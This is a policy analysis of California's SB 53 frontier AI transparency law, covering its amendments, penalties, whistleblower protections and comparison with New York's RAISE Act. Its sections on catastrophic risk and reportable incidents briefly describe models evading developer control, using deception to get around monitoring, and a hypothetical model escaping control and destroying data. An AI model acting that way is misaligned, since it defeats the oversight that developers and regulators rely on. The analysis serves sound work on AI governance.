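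The comparison supports learning about a technology before its harms become widespread, but it fits SB 53 less well because the bill is about catastrophes. Its whistleblower provisions usually would not cover an employee with evidence that a chatbot was harming teenagers' mental health. Wiener said the bill was never meant to address every risk from AI.

Much of the September letter repeats the August one almost word for word. It even says in one place that developers would report incidents to the Attorney General, though the letter correctly says elsewhere that the final bill sends those reports to Cal OES. Encode signed both letters and probably supplied the shared text. The groups made a new argument for the bill but took their description of its contents from its sponsors.

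Opponents of SB 1047 had said it would hurt start-ups. Senator Scott Wiener's office collected endorsements of SB 53 from several technology founders, which helped answer that criticism. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit said the bill would provide evidence for better policy, and Darius Emrani of Scorecard, a former autonomous-vehicle engineer, said transparency had made self-driving cars safer. Both ran companies smaller than those the bill mainly targeted, so they risked little by supporting it. Among the academic supporters, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained that AI companies faced "fewer legal requirements" than sandwich shops.

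### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, in the last week of the legislative session. It was the first large AI company to do so, and the San Francisco broadcaster KQED called its support a big win for Wiener.

In its statement, Anthropic said it would rather have one federal law than a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one. Several leading companies already published safety policies and test results, but only by choice. Anthropic's main argument was that as models became more powerful, a company might cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up with its rivals. If the law required all of them to publish, none could gain an advantage by stopping.

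This argument also suited Anthropic's interests. The company said it already did what SB 53 would require, so the law would require little change from it while binding competitors that might do less. The argument could still be right, since a company that wants to stay open about its risks has good reason to want the same rule for everyone. But SB 53 only partly removes the pressure Anthropic described, because a company can still weaken its own safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

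Anthropic had been less enthusiastic about SB 1047. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about the earlier bill. He thought the central idea was good but feared that precise testing requirements would soon be outdated. SB 1047 was somewhat less prescriptive than this suggests, because developers could have designed their own tests as long as they took reasonable care. Amodei also liked the lighter treatment of small companies, saying Anthropic did not want to stifle competition or be accused of doing so.

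The company still wanted three improvements:

- a test for coverage that is less likely to miss powerful models
- more detail from developers about their tests, evaluations and protective measures
- a power for regulators to update the rules as the technology changes

Wiener had amended the bill three days earlier, moving it away from Anthropic's requests on two of these points. According to the Assembly committee, the amendments simplified the disclosure requirements and removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology would advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the definitions. Anthropic clearly endorsed the amended version, because its statement describes the new confidential reports to the state on the internal use of models.

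Anthropic was more tactful with legislators. The three requests do not appear in its letter of support as the committee printed it. The company wrote only that no major piece of legislation is perfect.

### What the participants have said about the bargaining

Wiener said in July that the bill was a "working draft" and asked for feedback, according to MultiState. In an interview for the news site TechCrunch, Zeff's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* (2025), he said he had then talked to large companies, small start-ups, investors and academics. He said some large AI companies did not support SB 53 but were "not at war with it", as they had been with SB 1047. He thought this was because the earlier bill was mostly about liability and the new one mostly about transparency. Start-ups were less involved because the bill focused on the largest companies.

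The companies' statements mostly support this. A Meta spokesman told Zeff that SB 53 could be better but was a step towards regulation that balances safeguards with innovation. But OpenAI argued to Newsom that AI companies should have to comply only with federal standards.

Wiener called Anthropic "really constructive" but did not say what it had asked for, or whether its endorsement depended on any of the amendments. He doubted that it loved every part of the bill. He said that Newsom had laid out a path, that the bill's supporters had followed it "in order to come to an agreement", and that he hoped they had reached one. He was speaking six days before the signing, and his wording suggests that he had no firm promise from Newsom, or none he was willing to mention.

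The Assembly committee wrote that the September amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns, but this doesn't show who agreed to each change. The sponsors wrote even less in their letters and press releases about how they dealt with one another. On the day of the signing, in Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), Olle thanked Wiener and her fellow sponsors for getting the bill "over the finish line" and mentioned no disagreements.

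In their August letter, the sponsors told the Appropriations Committee that SB 53 would require developers to hire outside auditors from 2030. Four weeks later the requirement was gone, and Encode's September letter to Newsom does not mention it. Neither letter shows whether any of the sponsors tried to keep the requirement or got anything in return for giving it up.

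## What was given up to get SB 53 signed

Senator Wiener's bill left the Assembly privacy committee on 16 July 2025 stronger than it had arrived, with annual audits, a scale of fines and a duty to disclose capability thresholds. Over the next seven weeks it lost the audits, the heaviest fines and much else. The Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file on 20 August and released it nine days later with amendments. LegiScan lists new versions on 2 and 5 September and none after that, so Newsom signed the 5 September text.

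The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the hearing of 11 September lists 13 ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill since July, "to address opposition concerns". The committee did not match the changes to particular opponents. But it printed letters from industry groups in both months, so it is often possible to tell what they had asked for. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the July hearing gives the earlier text in full, with the amendments Wiener had just accepted. These are the main differences:

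| Subject | July 2025 text | 5 September text and signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue test for a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million, counting affiliates |
| Frontier developers below the revenue test | No duties | Short transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| Models covered | A large developer's general-purpose models, unless it explained why one was safe to leave out | Only models above 10^26 operations |
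| Changing who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Cyberattacks that count towards catastrophic risk | Model conducts the attack or assists in it | Model acts with no meaningful human oversight |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
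| Model deceives its developer outside a test | Always reportable | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Materially false statements | Unlawful | Unlawful unless reasonable and in good faith |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| City and county rules on frontier models | Allowed | Not allowed |
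| Risk assessments of internal use | Developer publishes them | Developer sends summaries to Cal OES in confidence |

The committee's list also includes the removal of contractors from whistleblower protection.

### Audits

In the annual audits, the auditor would have had to check whether a company was following its own safety protocol and point out any passage too unclear for anyone to judge compliance. The company would have had to open its records to the auditor, who would have sent the Attorney General a short summary within 30 days of finishing. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a fine of up to $10,000.

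The check on clarity may have been the more valuable part of the audit. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a protocol, so a cautious company lawyer would promise little and word it loosely. A promise to use "suitable safeguards", for example, is too vague for anyone to prove that a company broke it. An auditor who reported such vague wording every year would at least have shown the Attorney General where the problem was.

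In July the committee argued that the bill's goals "will necessarily require third-party verification", and compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. In September it noted that the bill no longer included the audits, but passed it anyway, 12–1.

It is not clear who wanted the audits removed. None of the letters that the committee printed contains an objection to them. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote in July about the bill as it stood before Wiener agreed to the audits, and again in September, after they had been removed. The committee did report that some people who commented on the Working Group's draft had doubts. They said that AI auditing was a young field without agreed standards and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. The 2030 start date already partly addressed these doubts, and it also meant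 that dropping the audits would save companies little before then.

On outside assessment, the signed law requires only disclosure. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and state in each transparency report how far they were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so. The bill's July text would also have required developers to disclose how much access outside testers had before release, whether the testers were independent, and what limits the company had put on their work or on what they could tell the public.

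### What developers must publish

The July text required large developers to describe their testing, safeguards and security "in specific detail". The business coalition objected strongly to this phrase. It compared complying to a bank posting the positions of its security cameras online, and feared that companies would have to keep using outdated safeguards because their published protocols mentioned them. The signed law instead requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. In September the coalition thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail.

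The security argument has some merit, but the July text already let companies redact anything that would endanger their cybersecurity or trade secrets. It also would have let a company replace an outdated safeguard by publishing a new protocol and its reasons within 30 days. The lost detail matters because the law makes a company follow its own document. A vaguer document is harder to violate, and no auditor will now point out the vague parts.

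The signed law also dropped several disclosures. The July text would have required a developer to publish its reasoning for releasing each model, whether it could promptly shut down the copies it controlled, and how far outsiders could reproduce its tests. The signed law requires summaries of the risk assessments and their results, but not the developer's reasoning for releasing the model in light of those results.

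The change on internal use may matter more. A company can use a model internally long before releasing it, and the committee warned that the most serious risks may emerge in that period. In July the bill required large developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule they chose. The law instead requires them to send Cal OES a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. California's public records law does not apply to these summaries, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff who need it. The office's annual public report covers safety incidents but not the summaries, so outsiders will not see even a combined version.

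Secrecy may lead a company to write more frankly about an unreleased model, since its competitors cannot read the assessment. But the state could have read published assessments too, so secrecy mainly deprives researchers, journalists and the public. The coalition objected even to confidential reports. In its September letter, it called quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them.

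In July, the bill banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk regardless of intent. The coalition wanted the ban to cover only intentional falsehoods, or at most intentional and reckless ones. The final exemption is narrower than the coalition wanted. It covers only statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that sincerely but carelessly announces that its model is safe can still break the law.

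### Catastrophic risk and reportable incidents

The signed law recognises three ways in which a frontier model can create a catastrophic risk:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
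- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk must also meet the casualty or damage threshold. The signed law kept a July amendment that favoured the advocates, which lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The amendments greatly changed how the bill treats cyberattacks. The July text counted a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The coalition replied that ordinary software can assist in one too. The final definition appears to exclude an attack on a hospital network that criminals use a model to plan and direct at each step, however many patients die. The definition does apply if they use the model to make a nerve agent, because helping a human is enough when the harm involves weapons of mass destruction. This distinction is strange, and the committee's only explanation is that the amendments narrowed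 and refined definitions.

The harm must now come from a single incident. The July text also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", which the coalition called contradictory and far too broad. Twenty linked attacks that each injured ten people would probably have met the July definition, but may not meet the final one.

The amendments added four exclusions. Information does not count if people can get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count either, nor does harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The exclusion for public information resembles one in SB 1047, and the Working Group had also urged lawmakers to focus on the risks AI adds to existing ones.

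Narrowing the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what developers must report, was a larger concession. Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt. Under the July text, the developer would have had 15 days to tell the Attorney General. Under the signed law, it has to report the theft only if it leads to a death or injury, and by then the thieves may have been running the model without its safeguards for months.

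The reporting rule for loss of control changed in a similar way. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $400 million worth of data, the July text would have required a report. The signed law probably would not, since nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion. Developers must still report any harm that results from a catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only category of reportable incident that does not require harm. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The July version of the bill required developers to report any such deception outside a test.

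The July amendments had also required a company to report the first time a model reached one of the danger thresholds in its own protocol, which would have given the state a warning before any harm occurred. The signed law does not require this report. Officials may still learn that a model has reached a threshold from the confidential summaries on internal use, and the public may learn it from a transparency report when the company releases the model.

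The coalition had complained that the triggers were vague and that developers would have to report incidents involving systems they no longer control, such as a published model that someone else has modified. Requiring injury makes some of the triggers clearer but does little about modified models, and the coalition raised that objection again in September.

### Which companies and models the law covers

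The committee took the July figure of $100 million in revenue from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published earlier that month. Nobody in the printed letters asked for a higher figure. The business coalition instead argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, and that the law's coverage should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The coalition repeated this objection when the figure rose to $500 million.

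The final text also covers some companies that the July text left out. Among developers that have trained a frontier model, one with annual revenue of $50 million had no duties under the July text, while those with $300 million and $1 billion had all of them. Under the signed law, the largest of the three still has all the duties, while the other two must publish a short transparency report, report incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. The amendments therefore reduced the duties of the middle company and imposed some on the smallest. They also added affiliates' revenue to the calculation, so a group with a large income cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary that earns little.

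The lighter duties are weak in that a smaller company would not face the civil penalty for failing to publish a transparency report. According to the committee, that penalty applies to large frontier developers that break the law.

Another amendment removed smaller models from the law's requirements. The July version required a large developer's protocol to cover its general-purpose models of any size, though the company could exclude those it considered incapable of catastrophic harm if it explained how it did so. The duties now apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law encourages but does not require large developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

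From 2027 the Attorney General could have changed the definition of a large developer by regulation. The coalition accepted that the law needed to adapt but did not want the Attorney General to have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was subject to it. The power was more limited than that phrase suggests, because it extended only to well-resourced companies at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that other companies posed a substantial risk, he could only send the Legislature a proposal.

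The Department of Technology's yearly advice, first due by 1 January 2027, can cover all three of the law's main definitions and may suggest tests based on what a model can do. But the definitions don't change until the Legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. In the findings of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

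The bar on local rules first appeared in September. Under the July text, the bill's duties added to those in other laws, so cities and counties could still pass their own rules for frontier models. The coalition did not ask for this change in either of its letters, as the committee printed them, although the change suits companies that prefer one set of rules in California. The advocates probably lost less from this concession than from any other, since they were seeking a state law anyway.

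### What the signed law requires

SB 53's central duty is that a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The words "comply with" were not in the July text, which said only "write, implement" and publish. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices
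- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing for them
- reducing the risks that the tests reveal
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that its own staff carry out the framework
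- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets round oversight

SB 53 requires a company to review its framework at least once a year, but it does not specify how safe a model has to be or which tests the company should run. SB 1047's duty of care remains in SB 53 only as a statement of intent. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but no operative clause requires developers to do so.

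Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. A smaller developer's report covers basic information unrelated to catastrophic risk: the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in the system card that companies commonly publish with a model. If a developer redacts anything, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

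Any frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to Cal OES within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The committee explained that such agencies can respond faster than Cal OES, and that the report to Cal OES is still due within 15 days. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

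Cal OES can also adopt regulations that accept federal laws, rules or guidance in place of the state's incident-reporting requirements. The federal standard must be at least as strict as California's and must aim to assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This gives companies some of the uniformity they wanted. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom argued for the state's role in shaping AI policy beyond its borders, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

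### How large the penalties are

The July text based fines on what a company knew and how much danger it caused. A violation counted as dangerous if it created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe.

| Violation | Maximum in July | Maximum in the signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation for free | $1 million |
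| Knowing but not dangerous, or dangerous but unknowing | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The committee describes this change as a cut from $10 million to $1 million, which is correct for the worst repeat offenders. The maximum for a first offence of the worst kind stayed the same, and the maximum for lesser violations rose. The coalition had asked for 60 days to correct mistakes and got none. It complained that a company could now owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error". A court is unlikely to impose that much for a paperwork error, because the law ties the penalty to the severity of the violation. But the advocates lost the one fine that might have worried a large company that kept breaking the law on purpose.

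The difference from SB 1047 is much greater. SB 1047's caps of 10% and 30% rose with the cost of the computing used in training, while SB 53's maximum is the same for every model:

| Computing cost of training | SB 1047, first violation | SB 1047, later violation | SB 53, each violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $1 million |

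SB 53's maximum penalty is 1% of the training cost of the $100 million model. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for counting as large, and a smaller share for companies with more revenue.

SB 53 is stronger than these figures make it look in one common situation. A company that refused to publish its safety protocol would not have faced SB 1047's percentage fines, but under SB 53 it could owe up to $1 million. That maximum applies to each violation, so a company that committed several could owe several million dollars. If a model caused a disaster, though, SB 1047 would have allowed far larger fines, and the Attorney General could also have sought damages.

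Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. Private individuals cannot sue over a breach of the disclosure rules, though employees can sue under the whistleblower provisions (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

The lower maximum also makes it harder for fines to cover the cost of enforcement. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff to handle reports, investigate and enforce the law. That estimate seems to date from before Cal OES took over the incident reports, so the department's costs may be lower. If the estimate is right, the state would need to win two maximum fines a year to break even. Under the July scale, a single $10 million fine would have paid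 for five years of enforcement.

### The votes and the remaining opposition

The Senate voted 37–0 for SB 53 on 28 May, but that vote is weak evidence of support for the final law. The bill did not yet require frameworks, transparency reports or incident reports, and it did not include the fines attached to them.

The Assembly passed the full bill on 12 September, but sources disagree on the count. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported 45–7 in a paper prepared late that evening and noted that the roll call was not available. LegiScan records 59–7, with 14 members absent or not voting, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) also lists 59 votes in favour. The lower figure is probably an early count.

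The Senate agreed to the Assembly's version the next day, 29–8, in its first vote on the disclosure duties. The briefing from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses correctly summarised the final bill, but it also reprinted two outdated claims from Wiener's office, that the Attorney General would receive incident reports and could adjust which companies the law covered.

The amendments did not win over the trade groups. In July six organisations had registered as opposed to the bill, four of them unless Wiener amended it. All six were still on the committee's list on 11 September, along with three more: a software industry association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation. The committee warned that some of these positions might be out of date, but the business coalition's was current, because its letter discusses the amendments of 5 September. Its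 members acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but still asked for more time to report incidents, a right to correct violations before paying a fine, and protection for developers whose models other companies had modified.

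## Whistleblower protection for AI company employees

The September amendments removed audits from SB 53, so no outsider routinely checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its framework, but he first has to learn of the violation, and the people most likely to know about it work for the company. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on whether employees can speak up without losing their jobs.

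### The gap in existing law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who tell a government agency or a superior about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the section does not protect contractors or cover dangers that break no law.

The second limit matters less in older industries. A chemical plant that leaks poison gas is almost certainly breaking a safety rule, so a worker who reports the leak is also reporting a violation. Few such rules applied to AI companies. In the Working Group's example, a company that released a model without following its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

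In May 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company said it would not enforce the terms. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

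SB 53's sponsors made the same case to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025, writing that AI companies' non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements often forbid nearly every disclosure the law does not explicitly protect.

### From SB 1047 to the signed law

SB 1047 would have let employees report a developer's noncompliance to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so employees could have reported such a release as a violation.

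The first version of SB 53 imposed no safety duties on companies, so the bill itself had to describe the dangers employees could report. The Senate Judiciary Committee supported this approach, arguing that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate AI models without information from insiders.

When Senator Wiener added disclosure duties in July, employees had violations to report again. The final law keeps both grounds, danger and violation, but limits who can use the first:

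| Subject | SB 53 in March 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that may not retaliate | Those that trained a model with at least $100 million of computing | All frontier developers |
| Who may report a danger | Employees | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Casualties that make a risk serious enough | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50, in a single incident |
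| Cyberattacks that count | Any on that scale | Only those a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other protected reports | False or misleading statements about managing critical risk | Any violation of SB 53's disclosure rules |
| Who must run an anonymous internal channel | Every company the bill covered | Large frontier developers |

The September amendments also removed contractors from the definition of a covered employee. The Assembly committee wrote that this left outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) without protection.

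### Who can report, and what

The law's phrase "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" is unclear. LawAI thinks a court could read it to cover only the few safety team members who work on catastrophic risk, or anyone with some responsibility for information security.

The text of SB 53 as signed gives some support to the broad reading. It defines a critical safety incident twice, once for the companies' reporting duty and once for the whistleblower rules. A theft of model weights counts under the reporting definition only if it leads to death or injury, while the whistleblower definition also includes thefts that lead to property damage or loss. Staff who guard the weights against theft therefore have a good argument that they are covered employees, even though their employer would not have to report a theft that caused only financial damage.

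A company's published framework has to cover only its frontier models, but the whistleblower rules also let a covered employee report a catastrophic danger from a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's disclosure rules, even if she turns out to be wrong. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers, but worries about how high the law sets the threshold for danger. Someone who finds a new kind of risk in a model can seldom estimate how many people it might kill. An employee also cannot report a huge cyberattack as a catastrophic danger if criminals are directing the model.

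The general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5, fills much of the gap by protecting any employee who reports a breach of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. An accountant or salesperson who learns that the company has hidden a reportable incident is protected when telling a government agency, but would not be protected for reporting a danger that broke no rule.

This partly solves the problem of companies ignoring their own safety policies. A large developer now has to follow its published framework, so a release that breaks it is illegal and every employee may report it. But if the framework is vague, an employee will struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke it, and smaller frontier developers have no such framework.

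Outsiders may also have trouble telling whether a company is covered. SB 53's transparency reports do not have to state how much computing power a company used. LawAI wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers and OpenAI was the only large one.

### Where reports go

Covered employees can report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct it. They do not have to raise it with the company first. They can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

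SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or warns the public, even when the danger is imminent. It also omits Cal OES from its list of recipients for protected reports, although companies must send their incident reports there. LawAI points out that an employee could still report a violation to Cal OES under California's general whistleblower law, since Cal OES is a government agency. LawAI also doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

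According to FindLaw's copy of the Labor Code, a frontier developer may not make or enforce any contract or policy that prevents these disclosures. This ban addresses the agreements that caused the 2024 complaints. The developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work and sending an equivalent one to remote staff, or by giving each covered employee written notice every year.

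Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Every month, the company must update the person who made a report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing.

LawAI found that this channel is open to some employees whom the ban on retaliation does not protect. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but the ban covers her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her. The law does not prohibit a company from trying to identify the source of an anonymous report, which is easier when fewer people can use the channel.

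LawAI also argues that the external channels lack any guarantee of confidentiality. This claim seems too strong for the hotline, because the Attorney General must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the Assembly committee's summary of existing law.

The Attorney General may pass an employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but LawAI sees no clear mandate for him to act on a danger that breaks no law. California's public records law does not apply to these reports, so outsiders cannot request them to see how employees have used the provision. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish every year anonymised, combined information about the reports he has reviewed.

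### If the company retaliates

An employee who sues must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor, though not necessarily the main one, in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. The company's standard of proof is higher than the employee's, which makes sense because the company holds most of the records about its own decisions.

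The employee can also ask for a temporary court order while her lawsuit continues. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it does not prevent the company from disciplining or dismissing her for unrelated conduct. If she wins the case, the court may make the company pay her reasonable attorney's fees.

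The fines for retaliation are small. LawAI puts them at up to $10,000 per violation, under the general Labor Code. That is 1% of the maximum for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules, and 0.002% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A lawsuit by the employee, which can also bring damages, is a more serious deterrent.

### An evaluator on staff and a contracted red-teamer

Suppose a large frontier developer employs an evaluator to test a new model for biological risks. She finds that it gives expert-level help in making a pathogen. The company's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that can do this, but the company decides to release the model without them.

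She clearly counts as a covered employee, and she has two grounds for reporting: the model may pose a catastrophic danger, and the company is about to break its own framework. She can go straight to the Attorney General, whatever her contract says about confidentiality. If the company fired her a month later, the timing would help her show that the report contributed to the firing. Once she showed that, the company would have to prove that it would have fired her anyway. She would keep her protection even if her tests turned out to be flawed, as long as her belief had been reasonable.

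Suppose the company had instead hired a freelance red-teamer for the same tests, and she had made the same discovery. She is not a covered employee, so SB 53 does not stop the company from ending her contract or holding her to a confidentiality clause. Section 1102.5 does not protect her either, because it covers only employees.

A contractor could use the public form for reporting critical safety incidents to Cal OES. But a dangerous test result is not an incident, since nobody has yet been hurt, and reporting it would not protect her from retaliation. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is an employee, but few people would risk their income on that argument.

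The exclusion of contractors is one of the law's more serious weaknesses. LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, so the exclusion denies protection to some of the people most likely to find a catastrophic risk. A company can also reduce the number of protected people by outsourcing more of its testing.

### The industry's objections

The business coalition still objected to the whistleblower provisions after the September cuts. In its letter to the Assembly committee, it complained that SB 53 "rewrites California's already robust whistleblower protections for just one industry". It feared that this would set a poor precedent and cause confusion between industries. It argued that existing law protects reports of illegal acts so that everyone can tell which reports qualify.

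That last point is a concession to the sponsors, who had described the same gap to the Senate committee in April. They said that in most industries a serious hazard already breaks some law, and that SB 53 would give AI workers essentially the same protection as everyone else. On this view, AI needs its own rule because it lacks the safety regulations that the general rule depends on.

The coalition's examples of existing protection are weak. It cited a section of the Labor Code on unsafe working conditions, which would not help an employee whose company's product endangered the public. It also cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protection for reports of safety violations, although that act mainly concerns corporate fraud.

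Its other objection was that "specific and substantial danger" is "inherently subjective". Researchers often disagree about which new approaches are risky, so companies and employees may not know when the law applies. LawAI shares the concern about uncertainty but concludes that it will discourage employees from reporting. LawAI's worry seems more serious, because an employee who misjudges the threshold can lose her job, while a company can stay within the law by not punishing her.

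New York's general whistleblower law also counts against the objection, because it applies nearly the same phrase to every private employer. According to CNYBJ, a business newspaper in central New York, workers need only reasonably believe that a violation has occurred or that there is a substantial and specific danger. California could have answered the complaint about singling out one industry by extending its own general law in the same way, but the coalition did not propose that.

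### How employee protection left the RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also once had a whistleblower section. As introduced in March 2025, the bill included a section on the "protections, rights and obligations of employees". In May, Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reported that the section would bar large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed AI risks. The penalty could reach $10,000 per violation for each employee.

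In September 2025, three months after the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, the California Assembly committee wrote that the act protected both employees and contractors. But the committee linked to print A, an earlier amended version. The legislature passed print B, and the New York State Senate's copy of that text has no employee section. If the committee described print A correctly, the last revision before the vote removed the protection.

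Governor Hochul's later amendments therefore neither removed nor restored the whistleblower provision. The New York State Senate's text of the chapter amendment contains no such provision and gives private individuals no right to sue over violations of the act. The codified version, which the Senate last revised in April 2026, has no section on employees either.

The lack of AI-specific whistleblower protections hurt New York's advocates less than it would have hurt California's, because the final act leaves rights under other laws intact and the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. New York's law has covered former employees and individual independent contractors since January 2022, according to the Greater Rochester Chamber's *NYS Whistleblower Protection Act*. LawAI adds that it can cover a danger to even one person, whereas SB 53 requires a risk to more than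 50. A freelance red-teamer may therefore have better protection under New York law than under California law, although only California passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI. New York's broader law helps few of the people the advocates had in mind, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California.

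## How New York's RAISE Act was rewritten

The RAISE Act lost two safeguards before the New York legislature voted on it. When Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill, his memo listed four requirements for AI laboratories: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), amendments removed the employee protections and a requirement that large developers hire outside auditors. The bill that reached the floor still required a safety plan and incident reports. It also banned the deployment of unsafe models, which Bores's memo had not listed.

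### The bill of June 2025

The Senate passed the bill near-unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The version printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied, regardless of revenue, to "large developers", meaning those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models.

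Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm if they worked, including cybersecurity that could withstand sophisticated attackers. It also had to describe in detail how the company would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and make senior staff responsible for compliance.

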